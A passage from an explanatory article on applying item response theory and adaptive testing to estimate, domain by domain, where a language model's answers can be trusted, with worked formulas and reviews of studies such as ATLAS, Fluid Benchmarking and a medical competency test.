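# Adaptive testing to find where a language model's knowledge can be trusted, domain by domain

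## Reliability thresholds, item response theory and adaptive tests

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. Psychologists and examination boards developed it for testing people. An adaptive test uses such a model to choose each question based on the answers so far, so that test-takers spend little time on questions that are far too easy or far too hard for them. Over the past decade, researchers have applied both to AI, particularly to large language models. These models answer questions on almost any subject, but not equally well. Much of the interest in testing them adaptively comes from the hope that a few well-chosen questions could locate the point in each subject at which a model stops being reliable.

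A hospital pharmacist who wants to ask a language model about drugs will usually find its reliability reported as a percentage. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 141 multiple-choice questions like those in the North American pharmacist licensing exam. GPT-5 got 92% right (95% confidence interval 87 to 96) and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% (81 to 92), though newer models have since replaced both. A score of 92% leaves about eleven wrong answers, and the pharmacist needs to know which questions they were. The model may be fine for routine matters if all eleven were intricate dosing problems, but not if the errors were scattered among the easy questions. The score would be the same in both cases, and the question set includes no measure of each question's difficulty that could distinguish them.

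The same complaint has also been made outside pharmacy. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this score gives no basis for an informed estimate of whether the model will solve any single problem, even for someone who knows that one problem is very easy and another very hard.

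Some evidence suggests that language models do worse on the pharmacology questions a pharmacist would expect to be harder. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026), a study from Leipzig, asked four chatbots whether the medication of 100 elderly patients needed adjusting, and scored 1,600 answers. For three of the four, answer quality fell as the patients' kidney function got worse. The chatbots date from October 2024, so their scores are out of date. If the same pattern held for a current model, it might be possible to say how impaired a patient's kidneys can be before the model's answer needs a second opinion.

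### Two meanings of "boundary"

The boundary of a model's knowledge can mean either a reliability threshold or a domain pass mark. A *reliability threshold* is the hardest level of question in a domain that the model still answers correctly at a stated rate, such as 90%. It is a position on a scale of difficulty, so a pharmacist could use it to decide which pharmacology questions are too hard to ask the model. A *domain pass mark* is a required accuracy over a stated population of questions in the domain. It doesn't need a scale of difficulty, and people can use it to decide whether to rely on the model for all of those questions.

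Pass marks are the more familiar kind of threshold. Kazemzadeh and colleagues used 75% correct to pick out weaker models for a further experiment. They call the figure a heuristic because the licensing exam's passing score of 75 is a scaled score, not a percentage. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews patients' existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs under an agreement with the state. In the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A licensed practitioner must authorise every request in this first phase, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*; in later phases only a sample is checked. The 91% is a rate over a defined population of requests, so it can be compared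 with a pass mark, but it does not show whether the disagreements involved the complicated patients.

Reliability thresholds are rarer in AI, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a well-known one. This running series of measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a human expert needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to that time, mostly on software tasks, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

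The stated success rate applies across tasks of a given level and need not hold for each task. A GPT-5 agent with a 50% threshold of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) also warns against delegating every task shorter than the 50% threshold, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

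### The curve behind each question

Methods for placing test-takers and questions on one scale date from the mid-twentieth century. In 1952 the psychometrician Frederic Lord published a theory of test scores in which the chance of success on each question rises with the test-taker's unobserved ability. The mathematician Georg Rasch published a simpler model in 1960, in which questions differ only in difficulty, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum introduced to the theory the logistic curves that most applications now use. Frank Baker's *Basics of Item Response Theory* treats Rasch's model as a special case of Birnbaum's.

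Psychometricians call a test question, together with its rule for scoring the answer, an item. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) describes each item by two numbers:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*P* is the probability of a correct answer, and *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability. An item's difficulty, *b*, is the value of *θ* at which *P* is 50%. Its discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply *P* rises with ability around that point. In Rasch's model, every item has the same *a*.

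Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. By convention, zero is usually the average ability in a reference group, and one unit is the standard deviation. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). When the test-takers are language models, the reference group is normally other language models, so 1.6 relative to last year's models does not represent the same ability as 1.6 relative to this year's.

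A teaching example from the Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) has three items with difficulties of −1, 1 and 2 and discriminations of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6. For a test-taker of average ability (θ = 0), the formula gives success rates of 92%, 18% and 23%. This test-taker is most likely to miss the second item, even though the third has the highest difficulty. The third item's low discrimination gives it a flat curve, so weak candidates do comparatively well on it, and it becomes harder than the second only above an ability of about 0.33. When discriminations differ, the order of the items depends on who is answering, which makes "the hardest level a model can manage" somewhat ambiguous.

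Multiple choice calls for a third parameter. Someone who knows nothing still gets a four-option question right about a quarter of the time, so the three-parameter model (3PL) raises the floor of the curve from zero to c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c = 0.25, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty b succeeds 62.5% of the time, so b is the 50% point only when there is no guessing (c = 0).

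A four-parameter model (4PL) also lowers the ceiling from 1 to d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The ceiling allows for slips, which are occasional wrong answers from a test-taker with more than enough ability. In AI evaluation, the item itself may be the cause. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025), a paper on testing systems that generate text, uses a curve with such a ceiling and gives ambiguous items as a reason for it. If a question's wording allows two answers but the key accepts only one, greater ability cannot raise the probability of success to 100%.

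Analysts estimate a, b and the other item values from the answers of many test-takers, a step they call calibration. (In AI, the word also has an unrelated meaning, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.) After calibration, analysts giving a test treat the item values as known and only θ as unknown.

### Reading a threshold off the curve

The reliability threshold follows from the 2PL in two lines. Set P to 0.9; then exp(−a(θ − b)) must equal 1/9, and so a(θ − b) = ln 9. The hardest item that the model answers correctly 90% of the time therefore has difficulty

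b = θ − ln(9)/a, or about θ − 2.2/a.

The threshold lies below the model's ability, and how far below depends on how steep the items are. For any other rate P, ln(P/(1 − P)) replaces ln 9.

| Stated rate | Distance below θ, a = 0.6 | a = 1.5 | a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 67% | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 2.31 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 7.66 | 3.06 | 1.84 |

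These distances are large on a scale whose unit is one standard deviation among test-takers. With flat items, the 99% threshold is so low that few real questions would be easy enough to reach it. Items in a domain seldom share one value of a, so the threshold is strictly a band, and reducing it to a single point requires choosing a typical steepness.

Guessing and slips change the result. With a four-option guessing floor of 0.25 and no ceiling, ln 9 falls to ln 6.5 because lucky guesses supply some of the correct answers. Guessing doesn't help in this way when a pharmacist types in an open question. With a ceiling of 0.95 and no guessing, ln 9 rises to ln 18. If the ceiling is below 0.9, that kind of item has no 90% threshold, however able the model is.

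Designers of adult literacy surveys have faced this choice of rate for decades and call the rate the "response probability". The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) examined a 1992 American survey that placed each task at the score where a person had an 80% chance of success. One task, writing a letter about an error on a credit card bill, was placed at 280 points under the 80% rule, 264 under a 67% rule and 246 under a 50% rule. From the same answers, the 80% rule put slightly more than 20% of respondents in the lowest literacy level, while the 50% rule put 9% there. The council thought a high rate suitable for licensing decisions and a lower one acceptable when the result has minor consequences.

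The survey's current successor uses a 67% threshold. According to OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, a person with a literacy score of 300 succeeds on 67% of items at difficulty 300, 95% at 250 and 28% at 350. The OECD notes that an earlier change from 80% to 67% did not affect people's scores or the precision of the scale. It changed the description of what a "proficient" person can do. Likewise, a language model's threshold can be raised from 90% to 99% by using a different point on the same curve, without a new estimate of ability. The result then depends more on the curve being accurate at that point.

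The formulas also show that a model can pass on one population of items and fail on another while its reliability threshold stays the same. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and every item in the domain has a = 1.5. It answers items of difficulty −1 correctly 95% of the time and items of difficulty 1 half the time. Its accuracy is 86% on a population with four easy items to each hard one, and 68% on a population with two easy items to every three hard ones. With a pass mark of 75%, the model passes on the first population and fails on the second, but its 90% threshold is a difficulty of −0.46 on both. Anyone who knows θ and the item difficulties in a new population can calculate the model's expected accuracy there, which they could not do from its accuracy on another population alone.

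### How an adaptive test runs

Computers made it practical to choose questions during an exam, and large testing programmes now use adaptive methods; Zhuang and colleagues name the GRE, TOEFL and Duolingo among them. Item response theory (IRT) reached language systems in 2016, when Lalor, Wu and Yu fitted an IRT model to many people's answers and scored software on the resulting scale (*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*). High accuracy did not always mean a high ability score, because the score also depends on which items a system gets right. Around the same time, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied IRT to machine-learning classifiers.

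Later advocates of psychometric testing wanted it to do more than improve scoring. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argued that testers cannot foresee every task a general medical assistant will be given, so they should measure underlying abilities, such as clinical reasoning, that would predict its performance on unseen tasks. They proposed this approach but had not yet demonstrated it.

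Zhuang and colleagues argue for adaptive testing as a way to find a model's "ability boundary". A model that gets an item of difficulty 0.6 right and one of 0.8 wrong probably has an ability between the two. Their boundary is θ, the point where the model is right half the time, rather than a 90% threshold or a pass mark.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents the adaptive loop as an algorithm. It tests whether models respond safely rather than what they know, but the procedure is the same for both. The algorithm follows Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues introduced in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025).

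The test starts from a provisional ability of 0, the average of the reference group. It then needs a rule for choosing an item, and the usual rule picks the one with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an item is expected to sharpen the ability estimate at a given ability. For the 2PL the formula is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half, so an item provides little information if the model will almost certainly get it right or almost certainly get it wrong. Because of the factor a², an item with twice the discrimination of another provides four times the information when the difficulty of both matches the model's ability.

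Suppose the first item has a = 1.5 and b = 0. Its difficulty equals the provisional ability estimate, so P = 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. If the item had four options and a guessing floor of 0.25, the 3PL formula would give only 0.34, because a right answer might be a lucky guess. Suppose the model answers correctly. A common way to update θ is to combine the answer with a prior assumption that abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then take the most probable value. This moves the estimate from 0 to 0.49.

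The test now recomputes the information of every remaining item at the current ability estimate, 0.49. An item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 again offers 0.56. An item with the same a but b = −1 offers 0.20, since the model would probably get it right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* notes that extra discrimination helps little when difficulty is far from ability, and indeed an item with a = 2.5 and b = 2 offers only 0.14. The test therefore chooses the item with b = 0.5, the model gets it wrong, and the estimate drops back to 0.13.

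The loop repeats until it meets a stopping rule. Spagliardi and colleagues fix the number of items in advance, while many tests of people stop at a target precision. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the summed information. After the two items above, the sum is about 1.08 and the standard error is 0.96, which is too imprecise to be of much use. A standard error of 0.3 needs a sum of about 11, or at least twenty items as informative as these. That is the number needed to estimate θ; the number needed to find a threshold in each domain must be calculated separately.

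Adapting a test helps more when the best items differ more between test-takers, and they can differ a great deal. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports which half of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, carried the most information at different abilities. The overlap between two halves is the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one. Under the 2PL, the halves for abilities of −1 and +1 had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with about 0.33 for two halves drawn at random. A fixed short test built for weak models would therefore be worse for strong models than a random selection of items, at least on that benchmark.

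### What the method assumes

*Unidimensionality* means that one ability accounts for what the items have in common. If pharmacology requires two separate abilities, such as recalling drug facts and doing arithmetic, a single θ does not distinguish between them.

*Local independence* means that, at a given ability, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. The updates above rely on it because they multiply the probabilities of the answers. Language models usually answer each item with no memory of the last, but this does not guarantee local independence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two items may still depend on some factor besides ability that they share.

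The curves must also rise, meaning that more ability never lowers the chance of success on any item. This requirement justifies calling the region below the threshold safe.

Lastly, the *item parameters must be stable* across test-takers and over time. Psychometricians call a change over time item drift. When an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, they call it differential item functioning.

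### Where the information lies

Fisher information peaks where the model is right half the time, but the pharmacist cares about the region where it is nearly always right. An item with a = 1.5 carries information of 0.56 at the peak, 0.20 where the model succeeds 90% of the time and 0.02 where it succeeds 99% of the time. By default, an adaptive test therefore avoids the questions that a careful user would want to ask. Items far enough from the peak provide almost no information. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), which fits curves with both a floor and a ceiling, finds near-zero information for a large share of items, especially for the weakest and strongest models.

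The test can calculate the 90% threshold as θ − 2.2/a without using items from the safe region, but the result is correct only if the slope a is right. A model has a 50% chance of success on an item matched to its ability, whatever the item's slope, so the items that best measure θ give no information about a. The slope has to come from the earlier calibration on other models. If that calibration gives a = 1.5 for a domain's items, a model at θ = 1 has an estimated threshold of −0.46. If the true slope for this model is 1.0, the threshold is −1.20, and the pharmacist will trust answers to items between those two difficulties even though the model's chance of getting each one right is below 90%.

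Time horizons show the same dependence in practice. METR acknowledges that a model's 80% threshold can fall when the model improves on very long tasks. The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. The new successes flatten it, and the flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks. Errors in the human completion times, which measure task difficulty, also shift the thresholds. In a later analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) expects this noise to lower the 80% thresholds generally and to raise the 50% thresholds, mainly for the most capable models. A tester who distrusts the slope can ask questions in the safe region and count the failures. Each answer adds little to the estimate of θ, but the count does not depend on the shape of the curve.

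## The case for a short adaptive test on one ability scale

Counting a model's failures directly takes many questions, and many of the answers provide almost no information about its ability. Supporters of adaptive testing want to ask only questions that the model could plausibly get either right or wrong. A few dozen questions should then be enough to replace thousands. The test places the model on a single ability scale, and the item curves convert that position into a predicted success rate on every other question in the bank.

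Test items differ greatly in how much they reveal about a model's ability. *DualEval* (2026) found that the 10% of items with the most Fisher information closely reproduced the full ranking of models in each of three domains, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 (identical orders would give 1). Difficulty alone was a poorer guide to which items to keep.

A tester could give every model the same informative tenth. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a fixed subset is ready to use from the start, but they expect it to waste some items on models they don't suit. The waste grows as the models differ more in ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training. The most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end.

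Choosing items by their information also keeps out faulty questions. An item with a wrong answer key often has a flat curve, since able models do little better on it than weak ones. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, using another team's list of labelling errors. A random test of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test of the same length.

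### Building the item bank

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes an adaptive test called ATLAS. The data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models hosted by the company Hugging Face, and cover five of its benchmarks: HellaSwag; WinoGrande, a set of problems about what a pronoun refers to; TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and ARC, a set of science questions. For each benchmark, Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated the test on answers from between 3,467 and 4,680 models, then gave it to another 386 to 521.

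Before calibrating, ATLAS discards every item that more than 95% of the models get right, along with items on which success barely correlates with a model's total score. This cuts TruthfulQA from 817 questions to 627. The 95% rule makes sense for telling models apart, but it removes the items on which models look most trustworthy. Suppose a domain's items have a discrimination of 1.5 and can't be guessed. An average model then has a 90% chance of correctly answering items that about 83% of models get right, and these stay in the bank. The items it has a 99% chance of answering correctly are ones that about 97% of models get right, so ATLAS discards them.

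The remaining items get a three-parameter curve each. Fitting thousands of these at once takes too much computing, so Li and colleagues split each benchmark into blocks of at least 100 items (50 blocks for HellaSwag) and calibrate every block separately. Each block then has its own zero and its own unit, and a difficulty of 1 in one block need not mean the same as a difficulty of 1 in the next. The models provide the link, because all of them answered all the items. If their abilities average m with a standard deviation of s in one block, and M with a standard deviation of S on the common scale, then a difficulty b in that block becomes

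b* = M + (S/s)(b − m)

and a discrimination a becomes a × s/S. The conversion only works if every block measures the same ability. By the usual standards the curves fitted the answers acceptably or well on all five benchmarks, and few pairs of items stayed correlated after accounting for ability.

Question difficulties can also be estimated from people's answers. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,815 multiple-choice questions from China's national competency test for medical undergraduates, calibrated on answers from more than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year students. Zero on the scale is therefore the average student's ability, and it doesn't shift when new language models appear. The examination authority keeps the questions secret, so models are unlikely to have memorised them. The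 researchers see this secrecy as a main advantage over public medical benchmarks.

### How short the tests get

ATLAS starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0, then draws at random from the five most informative items left instead of always taking the best one. The random draw loses a little information, but it gives different models mostly different questions, which makes a few heavily used questions less likely to end up in training data. On average, two models share between 11% and 24% of their items. The test ends when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen limit of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

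Average test length ranged from 30 to 89 items across the limits and benchmarks. The table compares ATLAS at its strictest limit with 100 randomly chosen items. Errors in ability are average distances from the estimate based on the whole bank. Errors in accuracy are average distances, in percentage points, from the percentage correct on the whole bank.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items asked by ATLAS | Error in ability: ATLAS | Error in ability: 100 random | Error in accuracy: ATLAS | Error in accuracy: 100 random |
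|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items place a model within 0.157 of its whole-bank ability on average. To convert an ability into a percentage score, they add the observed answers to the predicted success rates on the items they didn't ask. On three of the five benchmarks, 100 random items estimate the percentage score more accurately than the adaptive test does, although they also take more questions.

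A standard error of 0.1 should mean an average error of about 0.08. It roughly does on TruthfulQA and ARC, but the error on HellaSwag is nearly twice that, mostly because ATLAS estimates ability with one formula during the test and another for the whole bank. Using the same formula for both cut HellaSwag's error from 0.157 to 0.087, but the error on WinoGrande and GSM8K stayed near 0.14. Either the standard error is too low on those two, or some tests reached the limit of 500 items before they were precise enough.

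In the Peking study, 38 models took both the full bank of 2,815 items and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.316. The adaptive test needed 37 items on average, ranging from 23 to 73, and the strongest models had the longest tests. Its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. Testing a model took about eight minutes instead of nearly seven hours, which would let a hospital or regulator repeat the test at every update. For 34 of the models, the adaptive test results also correlated at 0.83 with scores on 141 open-ended medical questions graded by another language model.

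But the adaptive test agrees with the full bank more closely than it should. With a standard error of about 0.3, the typical difference between the two estimates should also be about 0.3, but Zheng and colleagues report 0.150. They also report that the adaptive test put all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. They credit this to clear gaps between the models, but many of the gaps are tiny. OpenAI's o1 has a full-bank ability of 2.25 and Google's Gemini Pro 2.24, and a test of this precision would order such a pair correctly only slightly more than half the time. It is very unlikely to get every close pair right. The study's simulation is a safer guide because the researchers know each simulated test-taker's true ability.

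### How much of the saving comes from adapting

In that simulation, most of the saving came from asking fewer questions, even when they were chosen at random. Zheng and colleagues created 3,600 artificial test-takers with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, and used the item curves to simulate their answers to items from the medical bank. To reach a standard error of 0.316, a test needed 89 items on average when they were chosen at random and 58 when they were chosen adaptively. Random choice therefore cuts the test from 2,815 items to 89, and adapting removes another 31, about a third of those left. With the length fixed at 50 items, the typical error was 0.398 for adaptive tests and 0.506 for random ones.

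On the real models, the errors were 0.150 and 0.174. This comparison favors random choice, because the researchers averaged each model's result over 100 random tests, which removes most of the noise. The remaining error was largely systematic. Random tests rated the models 0.130 too low on average and underrated the strongest ones most. The estimate initially assumes that a test-taker is probably close to average, and a short test full of easy questions does not provide enough evidence to overcome that assumption.

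Adaptive selection can gain little on the medical bank because the items are so similar. Their difficulties average −0.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.20, and nearly all their discriminations are close to 1. Items in the leaderboard benchmarks vary more, and adaptive selection sometimes gains more there. The error of a random test shrinks roughly with the square root of its length. By that rule, it would take about 230 random items to match ATLAS's 41 on HellaSwag, but only about 115 to match its 70 on WinoGrande.

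Other results are less favourable. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* compares subsets chosen by Fisher information with subsets chosen at random, by how well each recovers the ranking from all items. Choosing by information was not reliably better at any subset size. The paper attributes this to the measure, with some justification, since a random sample resembles the full set by construction. But that measure is also the relevant one for anyone who wants to know how a model would do on the full set. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), choosing by information clearly reduced the error of very short tests. From about 64 items onwards, the standard ways of choosing did about as well as random selection, and only the paper's own method, which estimates several abilities at once, still did better.

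Fluid Benchmarking most clearly separates scoring from the choice of items. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated a two-parameter model for each of six benchmarks on 102 language models. They left out fine-tuned variants, which would have filled the sample with near-copies. They then tested six other language models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each, saved during training.

They judged each method by two main measures. The first was validity, meaning how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to test the same thing, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. The second was how much the score fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, relative to its total change over training. A score that rose smoothly would get a value of about 1. Lower numbers are better in both halves of the table.

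| Method | Rank error, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, most of the gain in validity comes from IRT scoring. Replacing percentages with abilities accounts for 6.3 of the 8.2 places by which the rank error falls. Most of the reduction in noise comes from choosing items adaptively, which accounts for 11.7 of the 13.7 points by which fluctuation falls. At 500 items, adaptive choice adds little validity but still halves the fluctuation. When the test could stop at a set precision, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

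### Why supporters prefer an ability to a percentage

Supporters of ability scores think they are better measurements than percentages correct, as well as needing fewer questions. In Fluid Benchmarking, ability estimated from 50 adaptive items predicted models' ranks on a related benchmark slightly better than the percentage correct on the entire original benchmark did, with a rank error of 8.8 against 9.1. Li and colleagues found a larger advantage for ability scores on MMLU's college and high school chemistry questions. Model rankings on the two sets correlated at 0.904 when based on abilities and at 0.439 when based on percentages. This suggests that ability scores would better predict how a model will do on new chemistry questions.

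Ability can also distinguish models with the same percentage of correct answers. Two models in the ATLAS data both got 83.3% of the WinoGrande items right, but one has an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The first did better on hard items and the second on easy ones. The harder items had steeper curves, meaning higher discrimination, so correct answers on them raised the ability estimate more. In Rasch's model, where all items have the same discrimination, two language models with the same score on the same items always get the same ability.

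This is reasonable for a ranking but awkward for a threshold. Since the totals are equal, the model with more hard items right must have missed more of the easier ones. Its reliability threshold is still 0.6 higher than the other model's at any given slope. A pharmacist who went by the thresholds would trust it with harder questions than they would the other model, even though it makes more mistakes on easy ones.

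Users of an adaptive test also can't rely on the simple percentage of items a model gets right. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that this percentage need not be close to the model's score on the whole benchmark, because the test selects items that are informative rather than representative. In the Peking study, Qwen2.5-72B got 73% of the full bank right but only 56% of its adaptive items. Any estimate of the model's ability therefore depends on the item curves, which require a calibrated bank. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a new benchmark or a safety-critical task may not have one.

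The most successful studies have used one ability scale per benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues tried a single scale for all six benchmarks but went back to separate ones. During training, the model Amber-6.7B became less truthful on TruthfulQA, but its estimated ability went up because the shared scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, lists the single ability axis as a weakness of Fluid Benchmarking because it can miss behaviour specific to one skill. It recommends that researchers record which items an adaptive test selected and check that they cover the material.

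### Answers that are partly right

All these tests mark an answer as right or wrong. A pharmacist who asks for an explanation gets a paragraph that may be mostly right with one bad sentence in it. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as a grade from another language model or a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The curve now gives an expected score, μ, in place of a probability:

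μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Individual scores scatter around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ). The factor k measures how noisy the scoring is, and the researchers estimate one value for each dataset and scoring method. With k = 1 the scores vary as much as right-or-wrong marks would, and a smaller k means steadier scores. The researchers choose items using the information μ(1 − μ)/k, the earlier formula with 1/k in place of the squared discrimination.

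They tested the method on 21 models and five datasets, which included summaries, translations and open-ended questions. In each round they held out four models, calibrated on the other 17 and then ranked those four. The test concentrated on adjacent models in the ranking whose order was not yet clear with 95% confidence, and gave more of the questions to the cheaper of the two. It used about 87 items in total for four models, or 2% of a full evaluation. On average it ordered about 88% of pairs correctly, compared with 81% for random items at the same cost. A fixed subset of the most discriminating items reached about 86% and beat the adaptive test on four of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method.

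The adaptive test's high-confidence comparisons were correct 99% of the time, but it classified 51% of pairs as tied, compared with 26% in the full evaluation. Calibration cost as much as 68 complete evaluations, so the method starts to save money after about 70 uses on the same dataset. That many uses is realistic for a popular benchmark or a developer who tests every version of a model, but not for a hospital that wants to compare three products.

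Graded answers also make the meaning of a threshold less clear. An expected score of 0.9 could mean that every answer is nearly perfect, or that nine in ten are perfect and the tenth is worthless. For drug dosing, these are very different models. Balkır and colleagues' stated target is the ranking that a full evaluation would produce, and they do not try to settle such questions.

### From the full bank to a threshold

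The efficiency results in the other studies similarly show that a short test agrees with a long one on a model's ability or its place in the ranking. None of these studies checks whether the model gets nine in ten right on items just below a calculated 90% threshold. Estimating θ more precisely reduces only part of the error in that threshold. An error of 0.157 in θ moves the threshold by 0.157, while in the earlier example, using a slope of 1.5 when the true slope was 1.0 moved it by 0.74.

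A good ability estimate can reveal little about a threshold, as the medical bank shows. o1's ability on the full bank is 2.25, which, at the average discrimination of 1.01, puts its 90% threshold at a difficulty of about 0.07. That is almost exactly the difficulty of the average item, and o1 got 90.7% of the whole bank right. The curve predicts 94% correct at a difficulty of −0.4 and 87% at 0.4, and most of the bank lies between the two. A bank with items this similar in difficulty can rank models, but a doctor could not use it to decide which questions are too hard for a particular model.

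Zheng and colleagues do not recommend their test for that purpose. They describe it as a tool for screening and monitoring, and warn that language models can succeed on complex items and still lack basic knowledge that patient safety depends on. They suggest that later versions include a compulsory set of safety questions, some of which would end the test if the model failed them.

The savings also shrink when the test covers a single subject. Li and colleagues ran ATLAS separately on each subject in MMLU. In professional medicine, which has a bank of 218 items, ATLAS needed 95 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.1. Loosening the limit to 0.2 reduced this to 25 items but raised the average error in the ability estimate from 0.044 to 0.167.

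Most of the models in this research are old. Among the ARC models with a known release date in the ATLAS data, nine in ten came out before May 2024, though the researchers found the calibration still worked reasonably well on the later ones. Four of the six models that Hofmann and colleagues followed through training have about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The Peking study is more recent and includes models as new as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025.

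The benchmarks have aged too. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard that supplied the data for both ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking. Models were reaching the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and some newer models showed signs of having seen the test questions in training. If Li and colleagues recalibrated on today's leading models, their rule of dropping items that more than 95% of models get right would probably remove much of the item bank.

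## The case for a separate ability estimate in each domain

Suppose a test covering all of medicine estimates a model's ability at 1, but its ability on questions about kidney disease is only 0. With a discrimination of 1.5, the overall estimate puts the 90% threshold at a difficulty of −0.46. The model answers kidney questions of that difficulty correctly only 67% of the time. Asking more questions about the rest of medicine would make the overall estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

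The main argument for giving each domain its own estimate is that users need to know how far to trust a model on the subject they are asking about. A pharmacist who adjusts doses for elderly patients, for example, needs to know how reliable the model is on kidneys, whatever its average across medicine. Researchers have produced separate estimates by fitting an IRT model to each topic, by fitting all the topics together so that answers in one inform the estimates in another, and by listing the skills that each question needs. Separate estimates spread the same number of answers more thinly, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this.

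### One model per topic

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the first route with a system called MEDIRT. They started with 7,906 multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks. A language model sorted these into 11 topics from the content outline of the US medical licensing exam, and a clinician who checked the labels found 1% of them wrong. The researchers then drew 100 questions from each topic and gave all 1,100 to 71 models, the newest from August 2025.

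Before fitting any curves, Luo and colleagues screened the items with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among answers. In each topic they extracted one factor and kept an item only if its loading (its correlation with that factor) was above 0.30. This left 645 items, with the most (69) in biostatistics and epidemiology and only 31 in communication and interpersonal skills. They then fitted a separate two-parameter model for each topic, using the 71 language models as the reference group. They also tried a single multidimensional model of all 11 topics, but its estimates were unstable.

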